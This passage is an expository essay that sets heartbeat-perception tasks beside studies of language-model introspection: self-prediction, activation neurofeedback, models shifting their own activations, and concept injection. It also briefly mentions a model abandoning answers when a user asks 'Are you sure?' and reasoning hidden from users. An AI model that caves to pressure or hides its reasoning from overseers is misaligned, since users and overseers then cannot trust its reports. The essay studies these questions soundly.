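Because some trials contain the signal and others don't, experimenters can also separate sensitivity from the response criterion. In *Heartbeat perception is causally linked to frontal delta oscillations*, Haslacher, Reber and colleagues (2025) passed a weak alternating current through the foreheads of 24 volunteers, timed either early or late relative to the heartbeat. The volunteers judged tones that came about 250 or 750 milliseconds after the R wave. They were right 69% of the time (d′ = 1.11) with early stimulation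 and 66% of the time (d′ = 0.86) with late stimulation. The criterion hardly changed, so the stimulation seems to have affected how well people told the tones apart, though both the difference and the sample are small.

### When do people feel a heartbeat?

Whitehead's group originally played the in-time tones 128 milliseconds after the R wave, on the theory that people feel the pulse in the neck and that it takes about that long to get there. Later experiments with many delays supported this choice on average, since people most often judge tones to be in time when they come 100 to 300 milliseconds after the R wave. But the delay that seems in time varies between individuals, from about 0 to 400 milliseconds. One person may feel the beat in the chest and another in the fingertips, where the pulse arrives later, and people also differ in how they judge whether two events are simultaneous.

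Suppose Paul feels every heartbeat about 350 milliseconds after the R wave. Neither the tones at 200 milliseconds nor those at 500 match what he feels, so he correctly answers "out of time" on every trial. His hit rate and false alarm rate are both zero, which gives him a d′ of zero, the same as someone who feels nothing.

Suppose Nadia feels her heartbeats at 500 milliseconds. She says "in time" to the tones the experimenter counts as out of time, and the reverse, so her d′ is strongly negative. Guessing would not produce such consistent errors. Wittkamp and colleagues found d′ values from −4.48 to 4.48. An experimenter can count large negative scores as evidence of perception, but this would identify only Nadia as perceiving her heartbeats, not Paul.

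Adams, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments Suggest the Two‐Alternative Heartbeat Detection Task*, tried to find out how many people are like Paul. They used data from the Phase Adjustment Task, in which people turn a dial to shift tones earlier or later until they seem to match their heartbeats. Someone who feels the beat should keep choosing roughly the same delay. The researchers classed 55 of 381 people as perceivers because their choices were consistent enough. They analysed the 43 who kept to a fixed delay and left out the 12 whose preferred delay lengthened and shortened with the time between beats.

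The phone app in these studies detected blood arriving in the finger, not the R wave. Adams and colleagues therefore compared people's chosen delays with the ones that two-choice studies use with finger sensors, which are 0 milliseconds for in time and 300 for out of time. Nobody knows exactly how far a tone can be from a heartbeat before it seems out of time, so they tried three margins:

| Margin | Matched the "in time" tones | Matched the "out of time" tones | Matched neither |
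|---|---|---|---|
| ±50 ms | 0 | 1 | 42 (97.7%) |
| ±100 ms | 9 | 5 | 29 (67.4%) |
| ±150 ms | 14 | 6 | 23 (53.5%) |

Even with the most generous margin, more than half of the perceivers felt their heartbeats at a time that matched neither series.

None of the 43 people took the two-choice task as part of this analysis, so we can't conclude that all of them would fail it. Paul might notice that the tones come at only two delays and start saying "in time" to whichever is closer to his heartbeat. He would then get a good score without following the instructions. Someone with a loose sense of timing might accept both series as in time. Adams and colleagues think this uncertainty is itself a reason not to use the task.

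Some of the 43 may also have passed by luck. Each person's cut-off was the score that only 5% of random responders would beat, so about 19 of 381 people would pass the fixed-delay scoring even if none of them could feel their heartbeat. But luck can't explain the mismatch. For a person with a heart rate of 75, a delay chosen at random would match neither series 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, depending on the margin, and Adams and colleagues found higher figures for all three margins. A constant lag in the phone's timing might explain the mismatch, so it would be worth repeating the comparison with an electrocardiogram, as they recommend.

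A 1993 experiment by Brener, Liu and Ring, which Adams and colleagues describe, provides more direct evidence. It compared the two-choice task with two tasks that use a range of delays. The two-choice task classed 33% of people as perceivers, while the other two classed 54% and 50%. This could be because the two-choice task misses some real perceivers or because the other two are too lenient. Scores on the other two tasks correlated at .72 with each other and less strongly with scores on the two-choice task (.59 and .55, ignoring the sign), which is what we would expect if the two-choice task were missing real perceivers. However, only 24 people took the two-choice task, so the gap amounts to about five people.

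Laboratories also use different delays. Some have played the in-time tones right at the R wave and others as much as 300 milliseconds later, while the delays for out-of-time tones have ranged from 380 to 600 milliseconds. The same person could therefore pass in one laboratory and fail in another. If two groups of patients tend to feel their heartbeats at different moments, a study could find that they differ in accuracy even if they perceive their hearts equally well.

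The timing assumption also spoils measures of how well people know their own accuracy. Suppose Paul picks the closer series each time but reasonably reports low confidence, because neither series really matched. The experimenter sees low confidence despite perfect accuracy and concludes that Paul lacks insight into his own perception.

A test of a language model could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an experimenter injects the concept "ocean" at one layer and gives credit only if the model names the ocean in its first sentence. If the injection led the model to write about water, or to name the ocean two sentences later, it would get the same score as a model whose reports didn't change at all. A failure would partly reflect the experimenter's guess about what a successful report looks like.

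### Using more delays

One solution is to play tones at many delays and check whether the person favours some of them. The usual version has six delays, from 0 to 500 milliseconds after the R wave in steps of 100, with 20 trials at each. No delay counts as the correct answer. If someone says "in time" equally often at all six, there is no evidence that they feel anything. If their "in time" answers bunch together, the experimenter takes the middle of the bunch as the moment when they feel the beat. The width of the bunch, measured by the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers), shows how precise they are. Paul would do well, since his answers would bunch around 300 and 400 milliseconds.

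The task's main drawback is that its 120 trials can take up to an hour, and people may get tired or bored. It also leaves out part of the cardiac cycle unless the person's heart is beating 120 times a minute.

Researchers also disagree on how to score the task. A common method is a chi-square test, which checks whether the "in time" answers are spread more unevenly than chance would produce. But answers can be uneven in ways that don't resemble perception. Ferentzi, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiac Interoceptive Accuracy*, gave the task to 73 students, and 21 passed the chi-square test. If these students were feeling their heartbeats, we would expect them to answer "in time" most often at some middle delay and less often on either side. As a group, they differed from the others only at 500 milliseconds, where they were less likely to say "in time". When Ferentzi and colleagues also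 required the "in time" answers to form a narrow cluster, 14 of the 21 remained. Brener and Ring have suggested that someone who does feel their heartbeat might feel it in different parts of the body on different trials and so produce more than one cluster. That may be true, but it makes it hard to say what pattern of answers would count against perception.

### Turning a dial

The Phase Adjustment Task covers the whole cardiac cycle and needs only about 20 trials. In *The Electrocardiogram‐Based Phase Adjustment Task (PAT‐ECG)*, Hodgetts, Gallicchio and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory version with a physical dial. Participants heard one tone per heartbeat and turned the dial until the tones seemed to match what they felt. The tones' starting point in the cycle varied between trials, so leaving the dial alone would not produce consistent answers.

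To score the task, experimenters treat the time between two heartbeats as a circle. If the chosen delay is *d* and the time between beats is *p*, the choice has the angle θ = 360° × *d*/*p*. A delay of 240 milliseconds in a cycle of 1,200 is 72°. The score over *n* trials is

*R* = (1/*n*) √[(Σ cos θ)² + (Σ sin θ)²]

*R* is 1 if every choice has the same angle, and 0 if the choices are spread evenly around the circle, because they cancel out. A computer then simulates thousands of people choosing at random, and a participant whose *R* is higher than 95% of theirs counts as a perceiver. With 28 trials, the cut-off is about 0.33.

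Before the heartbeat trials, Hodgetts and colleagues had 91 people match tones to a vibration on the back of the hand. Someone who can't do this has probably misunderstood the instructions, stopped paying attention or had trouble judging timing, so failing the heartbeat trials would be weak evidence that they can't feel their heart. Seven people failed the vibration task. Among the 84 who passed it, 14 also passed the heartbeat trials under at least one of eight scoring methods, and ten passed under all eight. Most two-choice studies have no control task like this, so they may class inattentive people as unable to feel their hearts.

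Four of the eight scorings assume that a person feels the beat at a fixed delay after the R wave, such as 100 milliseconds. The other four assume a fixed phase, so a delay of 100 milliseconds in a cycle of 1,000 becomes 120 in a cycle of 1,200. Feeling the pulse arrive should produce a fixed delay. A fixed phase might come from feeling the blood vessel recoil afterwards, though this explanation is speculative. In pooled data from an earlier group led by Palmer, 3.5% of people were consistent only in delay, 3.9% only in phase and 9.6% in both. At rest, the heart rate usually varies too little to distinguish the two.

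The dial task requires people to be consistent, so someone who attends to the chest on one trial and the neck on the next may fail. The phone version might let people feel a pulse in the finger they press against the camera, although one comparison found lower scores with a phone than with an electrocardiogram. Adams and colleagues consider the task the only current measure that meets their criteria, but some of them helped develop it, and they say its reliability and agreement with other tests need more work.

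### Measuring the belief itself

Other researchers accept that people have beliefs about their heart rates and set out to measure those beliefs. In *The heart rate discrimination task*, Legrand, Nikolova and colleagues (2021) asked 223 people to attend to their hearts for five seconds while a finger sensor measured the rate. The computer then played up to five tones at a somewhat different rate, and the person said whether the tones were faster or slower than their heart. If the heart was beating at 60 beats a minute and the computer subtracted 15, the tones played at 45 a minute and the correct answer was "slower".

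Call the difference between the tone rate and the heart rate Δ. The chance that someone answers "faster" rises with Δ along an S-shaped curve known as a psychometric function:

P("faster") = 0.02 + 0.96 × Φ((Δ − α)/β)

Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion (the inverse of the function z used to calculate d′). The 0.02 and 0.96 allow for occasional slips. The threshold α measures bias. It is the difference at which the person is equally likely to say "faster" or "slower". If α is −7 and the heart is beating at 70, tones at 63 a minute seem to match it, so the person underestimates their heart rate by 7. β measures uncertainty. If α is −7 and the tones are 8 beats a minute faster than the heart, the person says "faster" 83% of the time when β is 15 and 98% of the time when β is 5.

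Legrand and colleagues call β the slope, although a smaller β means a steeper curve. *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of interoceptive psychophysics* (Courtin, Ehmsen and colleagues, 2026) defines the slope the other way round, so a larger value means more precision. Anyone comparing the two papers could easily mistake low precision for high precision, or the reverse.

A computer uses the person's earlier answers to choose each new Δ, picking the value that will reveal most about α and β. In a control condition, people ignore their hearts and compare two series of tones, which shows how much of the error comes from poor memory for rhythm. People underestimated their heart rates by an average of 7 beats a minute and were less precise about their hearts than about the tones. Courtin and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, found the same pattern in 513 people, with a gap of 9.4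 beats a minute between the heart and tone thresholds.

Neither α nor β shows whether a person feels anything. Mia is sure that her heart beats 70 times a minute. Her actual rate is 63, so her α would be +7, and her β would be small because she is so sure. If her heart sped up to 90, α would fall to −20 and β could stay the same. To find out whether her judgments track her heart, we would have to change her heart rate and see whether α stayed the same, as the pacemaker experiment checked whether counts rose with heart rate. This isn't a failure of the task, which Legrand and colleagues designed to measure beliefs, and beliefs may matter in conditions such as anxiety.

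The Heart Rate Matching task is a quicker way to measure much the same thing. People see a pulsing cartoon heart and use two keys to speed it up or slow it down until it matches their own. In *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task*, the results from three experiments look strange side by side:

| Experiment | People | Actual rate | Matched rate | Starting rates of the cartoon |
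|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 88.3 | 68.6 | 20–30 or 110–120 |
| 2 | 95 | 73.7 | 64.7 | 20–30 or 110–120 |
| 3, first session | 34 | 82.7 | 82.9 | 20–30 or 130–140 |

The third group seems remarkably accurate, possibly because the researchers had raised the faster starting rate and people's answers followed it. The midpoint of the starting rates was about 70 beats a minute in the first two experiments and 80 in the third, and each group's average answer was within about six beats of that midpoint. In the second experiment, people also settled on rates about 14 beats a minute higher when the cartoon started fast. The third experiment also used smaller steps and let people end trials when they were ready, so the starting rates may not be the whole explanation.

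### Counting with a forced choice

Pohl and colleagues adapted heartbeat counting so that experimenters could calculate d′ and the criterion. The person counts silently until a computer has detected between 7 and 11 heartbeats, and chooses between a range, such as "7–9", and an alternative, such as "fewer heartbeats". Choosing the range when it is right is a hit, and choosing it when the right answer is "fewer" is a false alarm. Someone who counts every doubtful beat gets more hits but also more false alarms, so a looser criterion alone no longer improves the score.

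Someone who knows roughly how fast their heart beats and has a good sense of time seems able to guess correctly in this task, although Ferentzi and colleagues suggest otherwise. If Mia's heart beats eight times in about 7.6 seconds and she assumes a rate of 70 beats a minute, she would estimate nine beats and correctly choose "7–9". The forced choice deals with the criterion, but it doesn't seem to prevent this kind of guessing.

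### Why do the tests disagree?

Hickman and colleagues' meta-analysis found a correlation of .21 between scores on counting and discrimination tasks, so one score accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the other. We would expect a stronger correlation if both tasks measured how well people feel their hearts.

Ferentzi and colleagues gave their 73 students the ordinary counting task, the forced-choice version of counting and the task with six delays. Scores on the two counting tasks correlated at about .4, but neither correlated statistically significantly with scores on the six-delay task. On the counting task, 27% of the students qualified as perceivers, compared with 29% on the six-delay task and 12% on the forced-choice version. Only one student passed all three. We would expect about 0.7 students to do so if the tests were unrelated, so this is little evidence that the tests agree.

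Ring and Brener take the lack of correlation as evidence against the counting task. Ferentzi and colleagues object that this follows only if the six-delay task is valid, and its scoring methods sometimes give conflicting results. They suspect that the tasks measure partly different abilities. A person has to notice a heartbeat to count it, but might make a forced choice using a sensation too faint to notice. Discrimination tasks may also partly measure skill at matching a feeling to a sound, which has nothing to do with the heart. In one study that the Heart Rate Matching researchers cite, the ability to judge whether sights and sounds were simultaneous explained about a third of the variation in performance on a heartbeat task.

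The tests' results could also differ because the tests err in opposite directions when measuring the same ability. Mia passes the counting task without feeling anything, and Paul feels every beat but fails the two-choice task. Enough people like them would make the correlation low even if both tests were meant to measure the same thing. But Paul should pass the six-delay task, and its results didn't agree with counting in Ferentzi's sample either. People like Mia are therefore a likely source of the disagreement. The students' average counting score was 0.70, which is typical of studies that don't strictly forbid guessing.

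Results from stricter instructions fit this explanation. In the first Heart Rate Matching experiment, the researchers told people to count only the beats they felt, and the average score was 0.31. Those scores correlated significantly with scores on the six-delay task, but only 39 people provided usable data for each task, and just 10% of them did better than chance with the six delays. Other results are mixed. *Heart rate and insula activity increase in response to music in individuals*, for example, reports a correlation of .34 between counting and a discrimination task and notes that earlier studies disagree about whether there is any correlation.

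We should also expect a low correlation if few people feel their hearts at rest. In the dial studies, only about one person in six passed. If the others were guessing, their discrimination scores would differ mostly by luck, which wouldn't predict their scores on another test. Even a large sample would then contain only a few people whose scores could agree because they felt their heartbeats. Adams and colleagues recommend giving the same people the two-choice, multiple-delay and dial tasks, each with a matched control task, to see whose results differ between tests.

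## Comparing a model's self-knowledge with an outside observer's

Mia scored 0.89 for counting heartbeats that she couldn't feel. A stranger in another room could have matched her by assuming a heart rate of 70 and watching a clock. If someone with no access to a person's heart does as well as the person, the score is no evidence that the person feels their heartbeat.

Researchers can run the same check on language models. They give a second system the same text as the model, but not the model's activations, and ask it the same questions. The second system's score is the observer baseline. If the model does no better than the observer, its self-reports need not draw on anything internal. If the model does better, it may have privileged access to its own states, or the observer may have been a poor match for it. Much of the disagreement in this research is about which observer to use.

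### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) applied this check to models' predictions of their own behaviour. A typical question quoted an unfinished sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked what the second character of the model's response would be. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions asked whether the model would give an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

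At first the models did about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, which means training it further, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had met in this training. These are the results for Meta's Llama 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o:

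| Predictor | Accuracy at predicting Llama 70B | Accuracy at predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model could. GPT-4o was the more capable of the two, so general ability can't explain why Llama beat it at predicting Llama. More examples didn't close the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. (The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.)

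The models also learned something about how often they would give different answers, although their training examples gave only the most likely answer, without probabilities. Suppose a model that has to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should predict that the second letter will be "a" 70% of the time. Training on its own behaviour cut the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while training to predict another model cut it only to 21.3.

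Binder and colleagues then changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself by training it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where this changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions therefore shifted with its behaviour, whereas the heartbeat counts of Windmann and colleagues' patients barely changed when the researchers changed the speed of their pacemakers.

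Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Before answering, the model would work out internally that it would say "Fuji", then report the second letter. This would explain why the models failed on questions about long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, because a model can't compose a whole story before producing its first token.

The advantage also disappeared on a more practical question. Llama learned to predict whether it would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and its predictions were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o's predictions about Llama. Apparently, Llama had no useful information about when it gives in beyond what the examples contained.

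### A more similar observer

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that the models Binder compared were too different from each other. Llama and GPT-4o were trained differently and behaved differently, so each might predict its own behavior best for that reason alone. Similarly, most people could predict their own order in a restaurant better than a stranger could, but an identical twin might do nearly as well without any access to the person's mind.

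Song and colleagues therefore compared 21 open models with different degrees of similarity. Some differed only in the random numbers that the developers had used to start training. The task was grammar. Take a pair of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so its preference for the first sentence is

Direct = log P(first) − log P(second)

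The experimenters can calculate this without asking the model anything. They also asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer, which is its Meta score. If model A has special access to its own knowledge of grammar, its Meta scores should correlate more strongly with its own Direct scores than with those of a nearly identical model.

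The grammar experiment found no sign that the models had special access to their own internal states. The correlation rose with the similarity between the two models, and a model's correlation with itself was no higher than that similarity predicted. The models had understood the questions, since all of them judged grammar better than chance by both methods. But a model's two sets of answers agreed only weakly (about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A second experiment, on predicting words, also found no sign of special access.

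Song and colleagues' result shows that beating a dissimilar observer is weak evidence of self-knowledge. It doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models needed training before they could predict themselves, because Song and colleagues tested models without such training. Binder's changed-behaviour test partly answers the objection, because the old and new versions of GPT-4o were very similar. But the test used only prompts on which the two versions behaved differently, and on those prompts a model that guessed from its current habits would match its current behaviour better than its old behaviour.

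### Reporting the sampling temperature

A model's sampling temperature can change from one conversation to the next, unlike its habits and knowledge of grammar, which are fairly stable, and the model has no way to read the setting. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one. They had more success when they asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge the temperature from that sentence. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

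Song and colleagues tested whether models' judgments of their own temperature as high or low followed the actual setting or just the style of the sentence they had written. They asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature was, so most readers could have given the same answers from the sentences alone.

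In a second experiment, each model judged its own temperature, and other models judged it from the same request and sentence. The model that had written the sentence did no better than the others, but this comparison can't tell us much because no model did better than chance. The requests for crazy and factual sentences may also have made the task harder, since they were designed to separate style from temperature. The two experiments do show that Comșa and Shanahan's examples don't generalise. Comșa and Shanahan had offered them as illustrations and hadn't measured accuracy.

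Comșa and Shanahan might accept all this and still call a successful report introspective. On some philosophical accounts, people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behavior and speech. A model could also write its trial sentence in a chain of reasoning hidden from the user. Song and colleagues reply that an outsider could still prompt the model for a sentence and judge that.

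### Labels made from activations

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique called neurofeedback to ask models about their activations more directly. In human neurofeedback, a scanner measures a person's brain activity while they look at, say, pictures of spiders. A computer turns the activity into a single score, which the person watches and tries to change.

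For language models, Ji-An and colleagues used short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral acts. They chose a direction *w* in the activations, averaged the model's activations over each sentence to get *h̄*, and calculated

*a* = *w·h̄*

They labelled a sentence 1 if *a* was above the median and 0 if it was below. Then they showed the model a series of labelled sentences, told it that the labels scored "the activation of your brain", and asked it to label a new one. The model had to work out the rule from the examples.

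One of the directions came from a probe for morality. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, from most to least. Llama 3.1 8B labelled new sentences more accurately as it saw more examples. It did best with the morality direction, and better with the early components than with the later ones. It did much worse than a classifier that could read all the model's activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of what goes on inside them.

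A model could also get the labels right without detecting its internal states, by noticing that sentences about kindness get a 1 and sentences about theft get a 0. Suppose an experimenter uses a heart monitor to label each minute of Tom's day "fast" or "slow", then asks Tom to label the next minute. Although the labels come from his heart, Tom can learn them by noticing when he is climbing stairs. A friend who followed him around all day could do just as well. Ji-An and colleagues do not claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

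### How much the words give away

Singh and colleagues checked whether a simple classifier could do the task from the words alone. They averaged the token embeddings in each sentence, taken before the model's first layer, and trained the classifier to predict the labels from these averages. The averages carry information about which words are in the sentence but not their order, and they include nothing the model computed from those words. For labels based on the first principal component, the classifier matched or beat the model's accuracy with similar numbers of examples.

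They tested the morality direction differently, by randomly shuffling the "moral" and "immoral" labels before fitting the probe. The resulting direction still gives every sentence a definite score, which no longer has anything to do with morality but which a model that could read its own activations could in principle learn to predict. Accuracy fell to near the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. The results were similar for a larger Llama model and for a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

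A model with limited access could still fail the shuffling test. Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models do worse on directions that account for little of the variation in their activations, and a probe fitted to random labels may well find such a direction. The word classifier is a stronger objection, because it shows that someone could get the original scores without any access. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of the task might still require access.

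They made a similar criticism of a task about conflicting beliefs. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models questions with a false claim attached. One prompt said that George Auriol worked in London (he worked in Paris), then asked where he worked. To measure how strongly each answer was present inside the model, they copied activations from many layers and steps of its response into a separate prompt and asked the model to talk about whatever they represented. The "belief dominance" of Paris is the share of these copies that led the model to mention Paris. They sorted these scores into three levels, then gave the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the level.

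Singh and colleagues trained two classifiers, each using only two names from each question. One used the subject and the false answer, and the other used the true and false answers. Neither could detect that the question contained a false claim.

| Accuracy | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
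| Classifier: subject and false answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier: true and false answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on a simple cue, such as how common a name is. Models have more information about famous people and places, and their answers about them may be harder to change through prompting.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the classifiers learned from 450 questions and the models from 30. The table shows that the names contain enough information to reach the models' scores, but not that 30 examples are enough to extract it. Training a classifier on the same 30 questions would settle this.

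Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also left the text unchanged and injected activations that encoded the false answer, which shifted the model's predictions towards that answer. An observer who only reads the text could not know about the injection, so the reports must depend on something internal. But Singh and colleagues point out that a model could be estimating the level from the names, as their classifiers do. Injecting "London" would disturb the model's representation of the names and so change the estimate, even if the model had no access to the strength of its own beliefs. The reports may therefore track something internal other than what the experimenters asked about.

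### Keeping the sentence the same

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their activations. The models could do this fairly well when they wrote their own sentences, for example by writing something kind to earn a "moral" label, but the effect was much smaller when the experimenters supplied the sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this smaller effect may not require a model to have access to its own activations. A model that has seen the labelled examples may be planning to write something kind, and that plan could show up in its activations while it processes the supplied sentence.

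Aoki and colleagues removed the examples. They told models to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score, without saying what the score measured. They applied a probe for sentiment, morality or truth to the model's activations on the sentence and converted its reading to a score from 0 to 100. In some sessions higher readings gave higher scores, in others lower readings did, and in others the scores were random. Someone reading the conversation would see the same sentence 50 times alongside the scores, and could not tell what the model was supposed to change.

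Aoki and colleagues tested four models on three kinds of sentence. For half of the 120 comparisons they used the probe's readings, and for the other half they asked the model itself to classify the sentence, for instance as positive or negative. In 45 of the 120, the results differed significantly in the direction expected if the models had control. The effects were small and uneven, with 24 of 40 comparisons significant for sentiment but only 8 of 40 for truth. They conclude that the models did not show reliable control.

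Still, 45 is far more than we would expect by chance, since Aoki and colleagues had corrected for the number of tests. Perhaps the models had a little control. Or perhaps a column of high numbers makes a neutral sentence seem more positive, as praise would, which would fit the better results for sentiment. Failure to control their internal states would not have shown that the models lacked access to them, because controlling a state is harder than noticing it, just as many people can feel their heart pounding but can't make the pounding stop.

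In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) had a "writer" model write sentences, which they fed to a "subject" model. They calculated a score from the subject's activations and showed it to the writer, which tried to push the score up or down over 20 turns. Each of five models was the writer for itself and, as an outside observer, for the other four. Most of the 42 scores had no obvious connection with the meaning of the text.

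Some writers are better at this than others, and some subjects are easier to move. Baldelli and colleagues estimated both from the pairs in which writer and subject were different models:

expected effect = average + writer's skill + subject's susceptibility

If a model can consult its own activations while choosing what to write, it should move its own scores further than this formula predicts. Google's Gemma 4 31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5 27B by 11, on a scale where 100 points cover nearly the whole normal range. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model had a significant advantage on its own scores. This test is better than Binder's because the outsider gets the same feedback as the model and the formula allows for differences in skill.

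Baldelli and colleagues then kept the sentence the same, as Aoki and colleagues had done, and asked ten models to raise the score in some sessions and lower it in others. Comparing the two instructions cancels any effect the numbers have regardless of the goal. For seven models, the difference was within 0.2 points of zero. The other three showed small but statistically significant differences of 0.4 points for Gemma 4 31B, 1.1 for Qwen3.6 27B and 1.8 for Qwen3.5 27B. Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that the random scores in their control sessions affected the models differently under the two instructions. Apart from that, this is good evidence that a few models can change their own activations very slightly without special training. But a model that can change an internal state may still be unable to describe it.

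### What makes an observer fair?

If Binder's models predict themselves by simulation, Singh and colleagues agree that this is privileged access, because an observer can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt. But they deny that it involves second-order representation, since the model only reads a letter off a word it has already worked out. Similarly, a person can tell which hand they would use to catch a ball by imagining the catch, without learning anything about the state of their brain. Self-simulation could therefore make a model's predictions about its behaviour trustworthy without giving us any reason to trust what it says about its current state.

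Even the claim of privileged access depends on what the observer is allowed to do. An outsider who could run Llama on "Near the summits of Mount" would see "Fuji" and know the second letter, probably with less computation than Llama needs to predict itself. In their temperature paper, Song and colleagues defend the standard that a model has privileged access only if no outsider can do as well with the same computation or less. Self-prediction seems to fail that standard, yet they cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access.

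Singh and colleagues describe another case where the answer depends on the observer. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with randomly chosen priorities, such as how much they cared about five features of a flat. The training examples never stated the priorities. When the experimenters asked GPT-4o how much weight it gave each feature, its answers correlated at .54 with the weights that drove its choices, compared with .10 for a version without this training. So GPT-4o beat an observer who sees only the question. But an observer who could watch GPT-4o make many choices could estimate the weights too, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them.

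A very good observer can also make real self-knowledge hard to detect. A doctor with an electrocardiogram will count a patient's heartbeats better than the patient can, but the patient may still feel some of them. When an observer does as well as a model, this shows that the model could have produced its reports without using its internal states, but not that it did. One remedy is to concentrate on questions that observers get wrong. The grammar study by Song and colleagues partly did this by leaving out sentence pairs on which nearly all the models agreed. A more direct remedy is to change the model's activations while keeping the text the same, so that an observer who reads only the text has no evidence of the change.

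## Asking models whether a concept has been injected

Lindsey injected concepts into the activations of Anthropic's Claude models without changing the text, then asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. The best models said yes and named the right concept on about 20% of trials. When he injected nothing, the released models never said yes in 100 trials. Since he first published the results in late 2025, researchers have mostly argued about why models report injected thoughts and why they so often fail to.

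### Lindsey's procedure

Lindsey picked 50 words at random, including "bread", "dust" and "secrecy", and built a direction for each from prompts like "Tell me about bread".

Lindsey then gave the model a short conversation in which a researcher says he can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model replies "Ok", and the researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Lindsey added the bread direction to the residual stream at one layer, from just before this question to the end of the answer. He tried different layers and strengths.

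Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to make sense, claim that there was an injected thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model can infer its state from what it has already written. In one answer, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and then reversed its denial.

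Claude Opus 4.1 did best when Lindsey injected the concept about two-thirds of the way through its layers, at a strength of 2 or 4. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". After weak injections, models usually just denied that a thought had been injected. Strong injections made the concept dominate the answer. For example, a model injected with "dust" reported seeing a speck of dust. Even stronger injections produced garbled text. Sometimes a model mentioned the concept while denying the injection. After an injection of "ocean", one model said that there was no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm.

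Opus 4.1 and its predecessor Opus 4 were the most capable models in the experiment and also the most successful. Among the other models, capability had little to do with success.

### What a 20% hit rate means

A model that misses four injections out of five sounds like a poor detector, but it may just need a lot of evidence before it says yes. We can estimate this with d′ and the criterion. Lindsey saw no false alarms in 100 trials, so the usual correction sets the false alarm rate at about 0.5%:

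d′ = z(0.20) − z(0.005) ≈ 1.7

*c* = −½[z(0.20) + z(0.005)] ≈ 1.7

Ana, the airport inspector who found 84% of the knives, had a d′ of 1.99. The model is nearly as sensitive, but its criterion is extremely cautious, while hers was 0. If the model kept its d′ but had a criterion of 0, it would say yes on 81% of trials with an injection and 19% of those without one.

These figures are only approximate, because a hit required the model to say yes and name the concept, while a false alarm required only a yes. If Lindsey injected "bread" and the model reported a thought about music, the answer counted as a miss. Its d′ for detection alone was therefore probably higher than 1.7. But the 20% comes from the best combination of layer and strength, and choosing the best of many results after seeing them inflates the result. The false alarm rate is also uncertain. A model with a true rate of 3% would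 have about a one in 20 chance of raising no false alarms in 100 trials, and at that rate d′ would be only 1.0.

The false alarm rate also depends on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without first explaining the experiment, it answered yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% of the time with one, a d′ of about 0.6. Only two of the 50 answers under injection hinted at the concept.

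### Separating thoughts from text, and disowning planted words

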